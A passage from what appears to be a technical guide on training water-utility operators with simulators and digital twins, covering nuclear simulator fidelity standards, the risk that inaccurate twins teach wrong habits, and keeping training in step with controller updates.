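According to Bainbridge, simple pictures are enough to teach people to recognise faults from steady readings on a control panel. Learning to recognise changes over time requires a dynamic simulator, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires a high-fidelity one. She adds that learning to recognise known faults doesn't teach people how to choose a remedy or deal with unknown faults, which no simulator can reproduce. Instructors should therefore teach general strategies, such as comparing independent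 measurements, instead of a fixed response to each alarm.

### The nuclear simulator standard

Nuclear power has much stricter rules for simulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires simulators used in operator licensing tests to respond as the plant would in normal operation, during sudden changes and in accidents. The relevant standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, applies to full-scope simulators of nuclear control rooms.

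The standard's 1985 edition set numerical tolerances for steady operation. Critical parameters, such as those that operators must watch continuously to run the plant by hand, had to be within 2% of the plant's values. Other parameters relevant to operation had to be within 10%. During faults and other sudden changes, values had to move in the right direction, and the simulator had to trigger the same alarms and automatic actions as the real plant, and no others.

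According to the American Nuclear Society, the 2009 edition of ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* requires a test of the simulated reactor core in every fuel cycle, judged by the acceptance criteria in the plant's own procedures. But the standard doesn't set criteria for how to use simulators in training programmes, so a simulator can meet it and still be part of a poor course.

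Water utilities shouldn't simply copy the percentages. At a pressure of 50 metres, 2% is 1 metre, which may be stricter than a trainee needs. At a chlorine level of 0.5 mg/l, 2% is 0.01 mg/l, which is probably less than the error of many sensors. The rule about alarms is more useful, because a water twin could match every pressure within 2% on a normal day and still be poor for training if its low-pressure alarm failed to sound during a burst.

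### Wrong lessons and controller updates

An inaccurate twin can teach operators to do the wrong thing. For example, an operator who has practised in a twin without the half-hour chlorine delay described earlier will expect the reading to respond immediately. At the plant, they might make a correct increase in the dose, then repeat it after 10 and 20 minutes, raising the dose by three times the necessary amount before the first change reaches the sensor.

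Learned simulators can be even more misleading. Someone who practised on the Avedøre simulator, with its odd response to the oxygen setpoint, could learn to cut the air when ammonia rises. Before any twin is used for training, experienced operators and process engineers should test it with the expected responses and the mistakes a trainee is likely to make. If nobody knows how the plant would respond to a fault, the instructor should say so in the debriefing.

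A controller update can make operators' training out of date. Suppose the old version starts the second pump when the tank falls to 5 metres, and the new one waits until 4.5 metres. If the level is 6 metres at 06:00 and falls by 0.3 metres an hour, the old version would start the pump at 09:20 and the new one at 11:00. An operator who knows only the old version might take over needlessly between those times. An operator who has heard that the new version waits longer, but not how much longer, might ignore a real failure to start the pump.

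Worm reports that changes to control software caused 1.7% of urgent alarms at PWN in 2010. Before a controller update goes live, operators can train on the paired runs that engineers use to compare the old and new versions. These runs show exactly where the new version behaves differently. Operators can practise on the runs with the largest differences, including some in which the new behaviour is correct.

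The training twin has to receive the same update. An early edition of the nuclear standard included guidance on upgrading simulators as the plant changes, according to the standard's foreword from ANS. For a water utility, that means recording which controller version each operator has trained on and keeping the old version in the twin as long as staff might have to switch back to it.
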